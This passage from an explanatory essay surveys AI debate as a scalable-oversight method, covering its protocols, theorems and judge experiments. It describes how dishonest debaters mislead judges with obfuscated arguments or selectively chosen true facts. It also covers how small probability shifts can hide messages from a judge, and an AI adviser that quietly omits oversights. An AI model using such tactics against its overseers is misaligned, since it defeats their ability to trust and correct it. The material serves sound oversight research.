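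The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. Suppose Alice wants to hide a false conclusion. She randomly picks a set of answers to falsify, large enough to change the result, while keeping each answer's chance of being picked as low as possible. If the best she can do leaves the answer most likely to be picked with a 1 in 4 chance, the fractional block sensitivity is 4.

In symbols, let f be the rule that combines the answers and z the list of answers Alice gives. A set B of answers is a "sensitive block" if flipping all of them changes f(z). Then

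fbs_z(f) = the largest possible Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each answer i, the weights w_B of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

The sum runs over all sensitive blocks. A standard result about such optimisation problems gives the same number in another form:

fbs_z(f) = the smallest possible Σ t_i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and, within each sensitive block, the weights t_i add up to at least 1.

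Bob uses the second form because he uses t_i to decide how closely to watch answer i. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is about 3.9. The total approaches 4 for larger collections with the same split. With 50 supporting papers out of 99, each gets a weight of 1, and the total is 50. For a claim that needs all n of its parts to be true, the total is n.

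The full debate fixes a limit ρ on the sensitivity and a depth d, and then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into subclaims and labels each one true or false. She loses if her labels do not combine to give her answer.
3. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i, and the debate continues on that subclaim in the same way.
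5. After d rounds the judge settles the subclaim that remains. Alice wins if the judge's answer matches hers.

If Alice's original answer is wrong, the false labels in each round must form a sensitive block, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. An honest Alice with a sturdy argument never loses, so one loss in many runs is enough to reject her answer. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and 293 runs make exposure at least 99 per cent likely. If each round had 99 subclaims, reading every leaf would take 970,299 checks.

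Li and his co-authors also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the judge questions and read the answers. Even if the checker has every advantage, including an honest Bob and a view of the whole argument tree, m questions improve its ability to tell a true conclusion from a false one by at most m/ρ^d. To be right 90 per cent of the time with ρ = 4 and d = 3, it needs at least 52 questions. The proof assumes that every leaf asks a different question. To get below this limit, a protocol would have to use knowledge of how the judge reaches an answer, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does.

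For external claims, the protocol's main advantage is that Bob needs to know little. The rival in the pipeline example had to know which weld was cracked, but Bob works only from the structure of Alice's argument and doesn't need to have seen an X-ray. However, the judge has to look up a leaf in every run, and an honest Alice must know the answers to all her subclaims.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

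The limit on sensitivity grew out of the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano found in their experiments with human debaters. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have prime factors but extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and supports this with two subclaims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false, but cannot reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

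The dishonest debater can keep splitting like this, each time choosing a subclaim with roughly even odds of being true. After ten splits, the flaw could be in any of about a thousand places. Barnes and Christiano thought this particular example would not fool a judge, who can learn to distrust claims that depend on factoring, but they thought similar arguments about physics problems were hard to tell from honest ones. An honest argument in their collection had about 30 steps, with less than half of it written out. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a leaf, and few judges can be that sure of a claim they cannot look up.

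They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it fails only when many steps are wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has Bob give each of Alice's subclaims a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If the argument is obfuscated, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and Alice cannot show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

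However, Bob can also defeat some true arguments in the same way. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion. By design, unstable arguments lose whether they are true or false, because the protocol cannot distinguish the two. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision uses the probability of each subclaim by itself, and Li and his co-authors show that this condition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity. Their own protocol handles the same problems with a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question separately instead of on average over many.

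An external fact that neither debater knows has much the same effect as an obfuscated flaw. If nobody in the debate has seen the archived rust report, Bob can say the disputed figure is as likely to be wrong as right, and Alice has no basis for disagreeing. Her case for the coating then fails unless it holds without the report. That seems the right result, though it leaves the city without an answer.

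### Debates in which nobody lies

A judge can also go wrong when every fact the debaters state is true, because there is too little time to hear all the facts. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this with a model they call a feature debate. In the model, the world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The debaters, who both know every feature, are asked for the value of some function of these features, also between 0 and 1. Each proposes an answer, then they take turns revealing N features each. The judge starts with correct odds for how the world might be, updates on what the debaters reveal, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate. The model leaves out lies about features, on the assumption that the judge can check one feature and punish a lie that the opponent points out.

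If the answer depends on no more than N features, the debate leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them. Kovařík and Carey prove that this guarantee fails with N + 1 relevant features, when the error can be 1 (the maximum) in the worst case and 1/2 on average.

In one of their examples, a bridge is safe only if all 20 of its bolts are sound, each bolt is as likely to be sound as not, and each debater may reveal ten. All 20 are sound. The honest debater reveals ten sound bolts, while the opponent reveals facts about the paint. The judge now thinks there is about one chance in a thousand that the other ten are all sound, and wrongly decides that the bridge is unsafe. Another kind of question depends on whether the number of features with a certain property is odd or even, and the judge's estimate stays at one half until the last feature is revealed. A debater can also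 raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix, so that the opponent must spend a turn revealing the fix.

Part of the trouble is that the model's judge, as Kovařík and Carey note, ignores the fact that debaters choose what to reveal. A judge who took this into account would notice that the opponent knows all 20 bolts and needs only one bad one to win, yet talked about paint, and would infer that none of the bolts is bad. That inference would give the right verdict in the bridge example, but only because the opponent knows everything. An opponent who had never inspected the bolts would have no bad bolt to show, whether or not there was one.

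When pieces of evidence are independent, the effect of a time limit is easy to work out. Each piece multiplies the odds by some factor, and both debaters present their strongest pieces first, so the judge's final error depends on the evidence each side had left to present. Suppose the odds that a bridge is sound start even, each of 100 routine inspections raises them by 10 per cent, and each of five alarming inspections divides them by three. All the evidence together makes it 98 per cent likely that the bridge is sound. If each side may present only five inspections, the judge hears five routine ones and five alarming ones, all truthfully reported, and concludes that the chance is below 1 per cent.

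The judge does much better if the importance of features falls off quickly. Kovařík and Carey consider a case where each feature matters at most half as much as the one before and each turn reveals one more binary digit of a feature. With 100 turns per debater, the error is at most about a thousandth of a constant that measures how sharply the answer can change. They also suggest a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the truth. If reversing the debaters' speaking order greatly affects who wins, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

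### Many papers, one dataset

Pieces of evidence about the world are often not independent. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and each of the 66 has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. If their flaws are unrelated, the chance that fewer than 50 of them are sound is about 1 in 5,000. If all 66 use the same dataset, and a fault in it would make them all unsound, the chance is 1 in 10, even though each paper is still 90 per cent likely to be sound.

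Li et al.'s protocol doesn't need errors to be independent, because Bob's weights catch any set of false labels that could change the result, however Alice arranged them. But the guarantee depends on the judge recognising a bad paper when Bob picks one. If the judge reads only the paper and the fault is in the dataset behind it, all 66 papers pass.

Listing the dataset as a separate leaf would help. If 30 of the 66 papers use one dataset and the other 36 are independent, a fault in the dataset would by itself reverse the majority. Bob's weights would then be 1 for the dataset and 1/17 for each other paper, and he would check the dataset about a third of the time. But Alice decides how to split the claim, and she has no reason to point out the link. Barnes and Christiano handle a related problem by letting a debater make the probability of one answer depend on earlier answers. An honest debater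 can then say that two claims cannot both be true without knowing which is false. This works only for links that the debater knows about.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same worry about AI systems that do safety research. Their results may be more correlated than those of human researchers because the systems share weights, data and training. Even correct results can add up to an overconfident assessment. The post of the same name says that debate has no good solution yet for combining correlated evidence.

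Human judges also tend to share blind spots, so they make correlated mistakes that adding more judges does not remove. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight.

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 paper *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way for debate to tolerate errors in human answers. It assumes that these answers are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before the judge, and Bob may choose a category covering at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate puts a question from that category to the judge, he may replace the answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such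 set of errors.

In the example above, Bob could choose "papers that use this dataset" and mark all 30 as unsound, which would leave Alice with 36 supporting papers and no majority. She would need support from several datasets, so that she kept her majority after losing any one of them, and a careful reviewer would probably ask for the same thing.

The phrase "a fraction of all questions" is ambiguous. If it means the questions that people ordinarily face, then papers on one narrow topic are a tiny share, and Bob could reject all of them and win every debate on that topic, as one commenter on the proposal objected. Debaters might also steer towards strange, rare questions that people nearly always get wrong. The phrase could instead cover only the questions that trained debaters actually put to the judge. Developers can observe these, but they would have to assume that people answer nearly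 all of them correctly. In the dataset example, 30 of the 66 papers that Alice counts as support use the dataset. If all debates looked like that one, the category would be far too large for Bob to reject.

Setting ε is also hard, because for many of these questions nobody has a correct answer to compare with the human one. One commenter on the post suggests giving a sample of questions to larger teams of experts with more time, to estimate how often ordinary judges go wrong. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, which the commenter concedes "isn't amazing".

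Bob also cannot write out his category in full, since it would have to cover every possible question. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff every time keeps his answers from depending on how the debate is going, and the developers can test him on sample questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would still have to think of every relevant weakness in advance, and the post leaves this problem open.

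### Choosing among true facts

A debater can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. In the experiments at OpenAI, dishonest debaters sometimes made a series of correct claims that together suggested something false, so the honest debater had no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano responded by adding to every round the question of which answer the claims support, so that the honest debater could move the debate to that question.

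This works when the misleading impression concerns the question under debate, because the opponent gains by correcting it. It is less clear what happens when a debater uses its freedom for another purpose. *Unexploitable search*, another proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of an AI system that offers sound advice about which experiments to run but systematically omits things the researchers have overlooked. One commenter replied that advice mentioning the oversight would score higher in a comparison, as long as the researchers could recognise its importance. The proposal's remedy is a game that makes the system, Alice, vary its choices. Her opponent, Bob, secretly picks a category of outputs, and he wins if Alice's output falls into it and he can produce a similarly good one outside it. Alice therefore does best by spreading her choices over all the good outputs.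 The proposal assumes that every harmful output has a harmless one of similar quality close to it, and even then it guarantees only that at least half of Alice's outputs are harmless. The same commenter doubted that the method could ever bring the share of harmful outputs close to zero.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives an example of this problem in debate. The judge must decide whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and Alice can prove it, but she also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Several sets of true evidence would win her the debate, and she picks the one that hints at neglected maintenance. Her opponent, Bob, has no reason to object, because the debate is not about what caused the damage.

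The mathematical version uses the debate about random oracles described earlier, in which Alice states a probability at every step. Alice now knows a hidden fact whose value is +1 or −1, and she shifts every probability by a small amount Δ, up for +1 and down for −1. The paper measures, in bits, how much the transcript reveals about the hidden fact.

If Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it should be. For K = 1, where d is 150, this covers shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points. The amount revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, where T is the number of steps, until the transcript has revealed a fixed share of the secret. At the largest of these shifts, Δ² × T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. Larger shifts reveal the secret faster, but Bob is more likely to notice them, stop the debate and win. With shifts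 in an intermediate range, Alice can reveal a good deal and still win almost as often as an honest debater.

The theorem shows that tiny shifts in numbers can carry a message, but it doesn't show that a person reading the transcript would come to believe anything false. The paper defines disclosure by what the transcript contains, whether or not the judge notices it. Its only evidence that a debater could steer a human judge's beliefs is the bridge example, which is plausible but untested.

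The proposed fix also lets Bob claim that Alice's probabilities have been drifting in one direction over the last W steps. The judge then estimates the correct probability for each of those steps and averages their differences from Alice's. Alice loses if the average is at least 1/(4d√W). Averaging over a long window tends to cancel random errors but not a steady shift. In the paper's analysis, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time, and an Alice who shifts by 1/(d√W) or more wins at most 1/150 of the time.

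The window helps only when W is more than 256, because the single-step check already limits shifts to 1/(16d), and 1/(d√W) is smaller than that only for longer windows. The judge must then estimate hundreds of probabilities for one challenge, where the original protocol needed one. Shifts too small for the window to detect still reveal something in a long enough debate. The check also detects only a steady drift, so Alice could move her numbers up and down in a prearranged pattern that keeps the average shift near zero. And because it compares numbers with the oracle's answers, it would not help a judge who heard only true statements about the bridge and never heard the ones Alice left out.

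## How well do judges decide when the debaters know facts they cannot see?

Researchers can test how well judges decide by showing the debaters information that they hide from the judge. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the judge reaches it. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, when AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks. They could not get debaters who think better than the judge, so they used debaters who know more.

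Such an experiment also needs a channel that gives the judge some of the hidden facts in a form no debater can fake. The results depend heavily on the choice of channel.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The two debaters see the whole image, and the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. One debater names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one. They take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has six. As in their one-pixel game with photographs, neither can misstate a pixel, but the liar can choose pixels that mislead. The judge picks the digit that seems to fit the revealed pixels better, and the debater who named it wins.

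The judge, a small neural network, classified 59.4 per cent of images correctly on its own from six random pixels. In the debates, the honest side won on 88.9 per cent of images. With four pixels, the judge alone was right on 48.2 per cent of images, and the honest side won the debates on 85.2 per cent.

The judge's accuracy alone and its accuracy in a debate are not strictly comparable, because it picks from ten digits when it works alone and from only two in a debate. But the experiment favoured the liar, who tried all nine wrong digits for each image and won if any of them convinced the judge.

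A search program, rather than trained debaters, played both sides in this experiment. Before each move, it tried out 10,000 continuations and used the judge's own network to predict the judge's reaction. The results therefore show roughly what happens under near-perfect play, which trained debaters may not reach.

The liar did much worse when it had to name its lie in advance. In another version, the liar did not commit to a digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong one. The honest side then won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

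The successful lies were concentrated among 5s, which easily passed for 8s, and 4s, which easily passed for 9s. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke. An honest debater therefore could not disprove an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 has ink. Debaters who can show only what is present cannot show that something is missing, and the same problem comes up with text.

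### Stories that the judge has not read

Most later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers picked questions that careful readers get right but hurried readers often get wrong.

The first results were disappointing. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for a right or wrong answer and support it with one to three snippets from the story. Their 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets, and some saw the arguments as well. Clicking on a snippet took judges to its place in the story, so they could confirm it was genuine.

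Judges did best when they had snippets but no arguments. On about half the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those, judges were right 68.0 per cent of the time with only the story, 73.3 per cent with snippets, and 71.7 per cent with snippets and arguments. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

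*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, because a lack of rebuttal might explain the earlier result. Its 16 judges, selected for their accuracy, had five minutes per decision. They were right 74.8 per cent of the time with the story and snippets, and 72.2 per cent after also reading arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that is not statistically significant.

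One of the questions shows how genuine quotations can support a wrong answer. An alien ship is carrying off its passengers, and the question is what the ship cares about most. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted lines in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argued that bounty hunters would also want them undamaged. The other writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This fact is decisive, but no quotation can prove it. A judge who could not read the story would have to assume that the first writer would have quoted a line about bounty hunters if there were one.

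In both studies the judges could look at the story, if only briefly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), they saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted exact quotations, so the judge knew that those words were in the story. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and could either end the debate or continue it for a small deduction from the score.

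One study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert, who argues for the right answer only half the time. Judges reached the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that someone with access to the whole story would be right about 92.5 per cent of the time. Nearly all the judges started close to even odds, so they were not relying on prior knowledge.

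On average, judges had seen 3.5 per cent of the story by the end of a debate and 5.8 per cent by the end of a consultancy, yet they did worse in consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent does not refute it, whereas a lone consultant has to back everything with quotations. If so, the judges were following the rule that Barnes and colleagues used, which works here because both debaters have read the story.

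The team also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time in debates and 80 per cent in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much per round as people did, and about a third of its quotations in debates repeated earlier ones. It was also worse than people at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 60 per cent of the time when a person did.

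### What the quote checker contributes

AI debaters first did clearly better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). A program marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched the story, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. For each argument, the system generated 16 drafts and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

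| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant, right half the time | 54% | 78% |
| A debate with verified quotations | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | At least 89%, by an estimate |

To see how much of the accuracy gain came from the quotations, Khan and colleagues ran debates with arguments only, with quotations only, and with both. The AI judge was least accurate with arguments only and most accurate with quotations only, where it did much better than with both. The arguments therefore helped the liar more than the honest debater, and the gain came from the verified quotations.

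In one tournament, the stronger debaters used more verified quotations. When human judges erred, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen weak quotations. AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told to ignore them.

Khan and colleagues say that without the checker, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had never seen the real one could not tell. They expect useful debates to rest on evidence that someone can verify, such as trusted sources or experimental data, but they note that a model may also know things it cannot cite.

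An exact match shows that a text contains the quoted words. That is nearly all a judge needs for a question about a story, because the story determines what is true in it. In the bridge dispute, a match would settle what figure the archived report gives, but somebody would still have to establish that the report was genuine and that the trial was sound.

The exchanges between debaters seem to have mattered less than the evidence. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and that letting human judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where debaters learned by playing against themselves, the judge was right on 65.7 per cent of harder questions with debate, 62.0 per cent with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without replying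 to each other, and 56.7 per cent with one consultant. On easier questions, two consultants did about as well as debate, at 82.2 and 82.5 per cent. Most of the gain over one consultant therefore came from hearing a case for each side.

These experiments therefore mainly tested whether two opposing debaters would pick out the right passages for a judge who could not read the whole text. They hardly tested how debaters narrow a dispute step by step to a leaf claim.

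### Hidden text compared with hidden skill

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, checked whether the benefit extends to judges who lack skill rather than information. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and a program verified quotations from it. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and had no hidden text. The ninth combined questions with images that everyone could see. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

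When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat both consultancy and answering without help, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Every judge, including Gemma 7B, did better still when it read the article. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak judge uses information best when it has direct access to it. Debate is a useful substitute for reading when the text is too long or unavailable.

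The benefit of debate mostly disappeared when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Only one judge, GPT-3.5, did significantly better with debate than alone. The difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 could have been chance. Gemma 7B did better without debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as able as the debaters. There was no significant difference on the image questions.

Debate has shown its clearest gains in experiments where the debaters hold facts that the judge lacks. Those experiments also gave the judge verified quotations, which makes them weaker evidence about external claims. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, for example, the judge is told to distrust any quotation that a program has not marked as verified. When the judge has no such help and must rely on its own ability to follow an argument, the gains have been much smaller.

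Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the experimenters make the consultant defend a false answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids this by not assigning false positions. Instead, a critic assesses a proposed answer, and the judge sees both the answer and the whole problem. This is closer to how developers would use debate in training, but it does not test how well judges decide when they cannot see the facts.

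### When a few fact checks make the judge worse

In 2026, one researcher let the judge look up facts to check external claims and found that a small number of checks did harm.

The researcher used an AI model to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, with their states, histories and unresolved conflicts, and 106 questions about them. Each question required several facts and some interpretation. One was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a league of states compared with its rival. The correct answer was that the blockade had strengthened the league by forcing it to develop iron-smelting, while the rival lost 60 per cent of its toll revenue. The prepared wrong answer was that the blockade had weakened the league, which lost access to tin and had to pay for an inferior substitute.

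Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, debated each question for three rounds, and both could read the description. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and saw only the transcript. It could also send a limited number of queries to an oracle, another copy of the 70B model that could read the description. Each query had to ask whether the text supported a particular assertion, and the oracle was to answer yes, no, or that the text did not address it. With three debates per question, there were 318 debates at each query limit except the highest, which the researcher tried on only 39.

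| Questions allowed to the oracle | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The 70B judge gave 6 wrong verdicts without the oracle and 30 with two oracle questions. The researcher read the debates in which a judge had been right without the oracle and wrong with it, and found two main causes of the errors.

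About 60 per cent of the 70B judge's new errors began with a bad answer from the oracle. The judge asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle answered no. In one case the judge asked whether a state had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". According to the description, the state had paid, and there was no mention of a dispute. The oracle should have replied that the text did not cover the point, but it answered no, and the honest debater lost credibility.

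In about 80 per cent of the 8B judge's new errors, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge took this as a reason to believe the rest of that debater's case.

Both errors come from giving one check too much weight. Suppose a judge is 98 per cent sure of one side, whose whole case depends on one claim. A checker that is wrong one time in twenty marks the claim as false. The judge should still be about 72 per cent sure of that side, because a mistake by the checker is more likely than a false claim. Changing the verdict would be an error, and a judge who is already nearly always right has more to lose than to gain from a faulty check.

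The theorems about oracles don't cover this arrangement, because the judge picked the claim, the verdict didn't have to follow the oracle's answer, and the oracle made mistakes. An arrangement closer to the theory would let the debaters choose which claim to check, and the oracle's answer would decide the verdict only if both debaters had agreed that the case depended on that claim.

The 318 debates carry less information than 318 separate questions would, because three debates about the same question probably tend to go wrong together. The perfect record with 20 questions comes from 39 debates, and a judge with the 5.3 per cent error rate seen with five questions would still get through 39 debates without an error about one time in eight. The models are also small by the standards of 2026, and a more careful oracle might have removed most of the 70B judge's new errors.

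In the row for zero questions, the 70B judge could not check any facts about the invented continent, yet the dishonest side won only 1.9 per cent of the time. Khan and colleagues had predicted that a liar could invent any story in these conditions. The researcher's sample debate suggests why this did not happen. The dishonest debater accepted that the league's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output, but called the figure misleading because it left out the cost. It also accepted that the rival had lost tolls, but called the loss temporary. The two sides agreed on the facts and argued about what they meant, which a judge can assess from the transcript.

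If that sample is typical, the low figure shows that this judge could weigh interpretations when nobody lied about the facts. Khan and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in their debaters, which often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Developers train these models to be honest, which may make them worse at lying. The researcher tried no dishonest strategy beyond arguing for the wrong answer as convincingly as possible. A debater trained to win might learn that it can safely invent a toll record when nobody can look it up.

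### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the reading experiments had no view about the stories beforehand, but judges often do have views on questions about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied this with claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. The right answers came from a collection of claims that experts had checked against scientific articles.

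The team recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence level, then spent three rounds either with two copies of GPT-4o on opposite sides or with one copy that defended a randomly chosen answer. The copies received relevant sources for each claim and cited them. The team collected 448 sessions of each kind.

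Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a session with a single adviser. Debate's advantage was largest for judges with mainstream views, who ended 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Sceptics improved with both, rising from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent with debate, and the 4.7-point difference between the two could be due to chance.

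A lone adviser persuaded judges more often when arguing for the right answer, but still often misled them when arguing for the wrong one. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched about three quarters of the time when the adviser argued for the right one. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the adviser argued against it. Among judges with mainstream views, a session changed a right answer into a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time with debate and 22.9 per cent of the time with one adviser.

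Judges remained overconfident in both formats. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25 on the usual scale, so even after a debate the judges' probabilities were only slightly more useful than that.

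AI judges given a description of a person's background and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time, more often than the human judges, while AI judges without one were right 69.8 per cent of the time. The version of the study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds climate change as a second topic. Across the two topics, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that human judges did 4 to 10 per cent better with debate than with a single adviser.

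This is the closest these experiments come to external claims of practical importance, since no judge could test a mask during the session. But the team kept only claims that reliable sources could settle, and dropped those whose answer was likely to change. That made it possible to score the judges. It also excluded claims that no trusted source can settle yet, such as those made early in an epidemic, when a public authority would most want help.

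### Questions that the debaters cannot answer either

In all these experiments, the debaters had access to the relevant facts, so an honest debater could recognise a false statement even if the judge could not. External claims are hardest when the honest debater cannot see the facts either.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses questions for which neither the judge nor the debaters have a correct answer to go by. Its debaters chose which position to defend, then argued to AI judges playing characters such as a vindictive person who favours vigilante justice. They were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. That would help a judge if the debaters' beliefs were usually right, but without correct answers the experiment can measure only persuasiveness. If the debaters have not seen how a coin landed, their beliefs about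 it have no connection with the fact, so their sincerity would not help the judge.

Researchers could still test such cases by hiding the fact from one or both debaters while knowing it themselves. For example, if neither debater had seen the coin, researchers could measure how far judges moved from even odds. None of the experiments described here did this. Michael and colleagues hope that a debate too hard to follow will at least leave the judge unsure. Their judges often did admit doubt, but those who claimed to be 90 to 100 per cent sure were right less often than that.

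AI judges may be worse at staying unsure. Khan and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo the same debates twice, with the order of the answers swapped. It sometimes reversed its verdict, and in a quarter of those cases it was still more than 98 per cent confident. Such a judge would rule confidently on the unseen coin, and its ruling could depend on which answer was listed first.

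## Can the debaters settle a dispute by proposing an experiment?

When neither debater has seen the fact in dispute, an experiment can sometimes reveal it, but more argument cannot. An experiment would also help with questions like the slinky one that Barnes and colleagues dropped, because a judge who only needs to know what a slinky does can watch one.

A debate could include experiments as follows:

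1. A debater names a test and describes exactly how to run it.
2. Both debaters say how likely each result is if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false.
3. Somebody outside the debate runs the test.
4. The judge becomes more or less sure of the claim, by an amount that follows from those numbers.

Scientists with rival theories sometimes do much the same thing, called adversarial collaboration. They agree on an experiment and on what each theory predicts before collecting data.

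The predictions in step 2 show whether the test is worth running, since a result both sides expect cannot favour either. They should be probabilities, because even a good test sometimes goes wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. If Alice says the coating will certainly pass the corrosion test, one panel that fails by chance refutes her. If she says a good coating passes nine times in ten, that failure counts against her but doesn't refute her.

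All this supposes that whoever runs the test reports the reading honestly, which is a separate problem.

### Tests that nobody has to run

In the cat-or-dog game, the two debaters, Alice and Bob, may each reveal only one pixel of a photograph that the judge cannot see. Irving and colleagues say that this limit is not serious, because Alice can describe a hundred pixels in words, and the judge can believe her about all of them without seeing any, as long as Bob does not use his pixel to contradict her. The same game would work with a hidden Wikipedia page and a limit of one word per debater.

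The threat of a test can likewise replace the test. Suppose either debater may demand the six-week corrosion test, and the judge will rule by the result. If Bob knows the coating would fail, he demands the test. If he doesn't demand it, the judge has some reason to believe Alice's claim, and the city saves the fee.

How much reason depends on what Bob knows. In the game, he sees the whole photograph. Suppose instead that the judge starts at even odds, and that if the coating is bad, there is a probability k that Bob knows this and demands the test. If he stays silent, the probability that the coating is good is

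0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − k)) = 1 / (2 − k).

With k = 1, Bob's silence makes the judge certain. With k = 0.5, it raises the judge's confidence to 67 per cent, and with k = 0 it leaves that confidence at 50 per cent. The judge therefore learns nothing from the silence of a rival who has never handled the coating. Bob's silence is also weak evidence if the test would cost him more than he could gain by winning.

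If neither debater knows the answer, the best response may be that nobody can tell without a test. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission. Alice could say that nobody knows how long the coating will last until a laboratory has tested it, and Bob could beat her only by showing that existing evidence already settles the matter. They warn that debate becomes useless if saying that nothing can be known always wins. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice a debater who failed to admit ignorance when it should have.

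### What a test is worth

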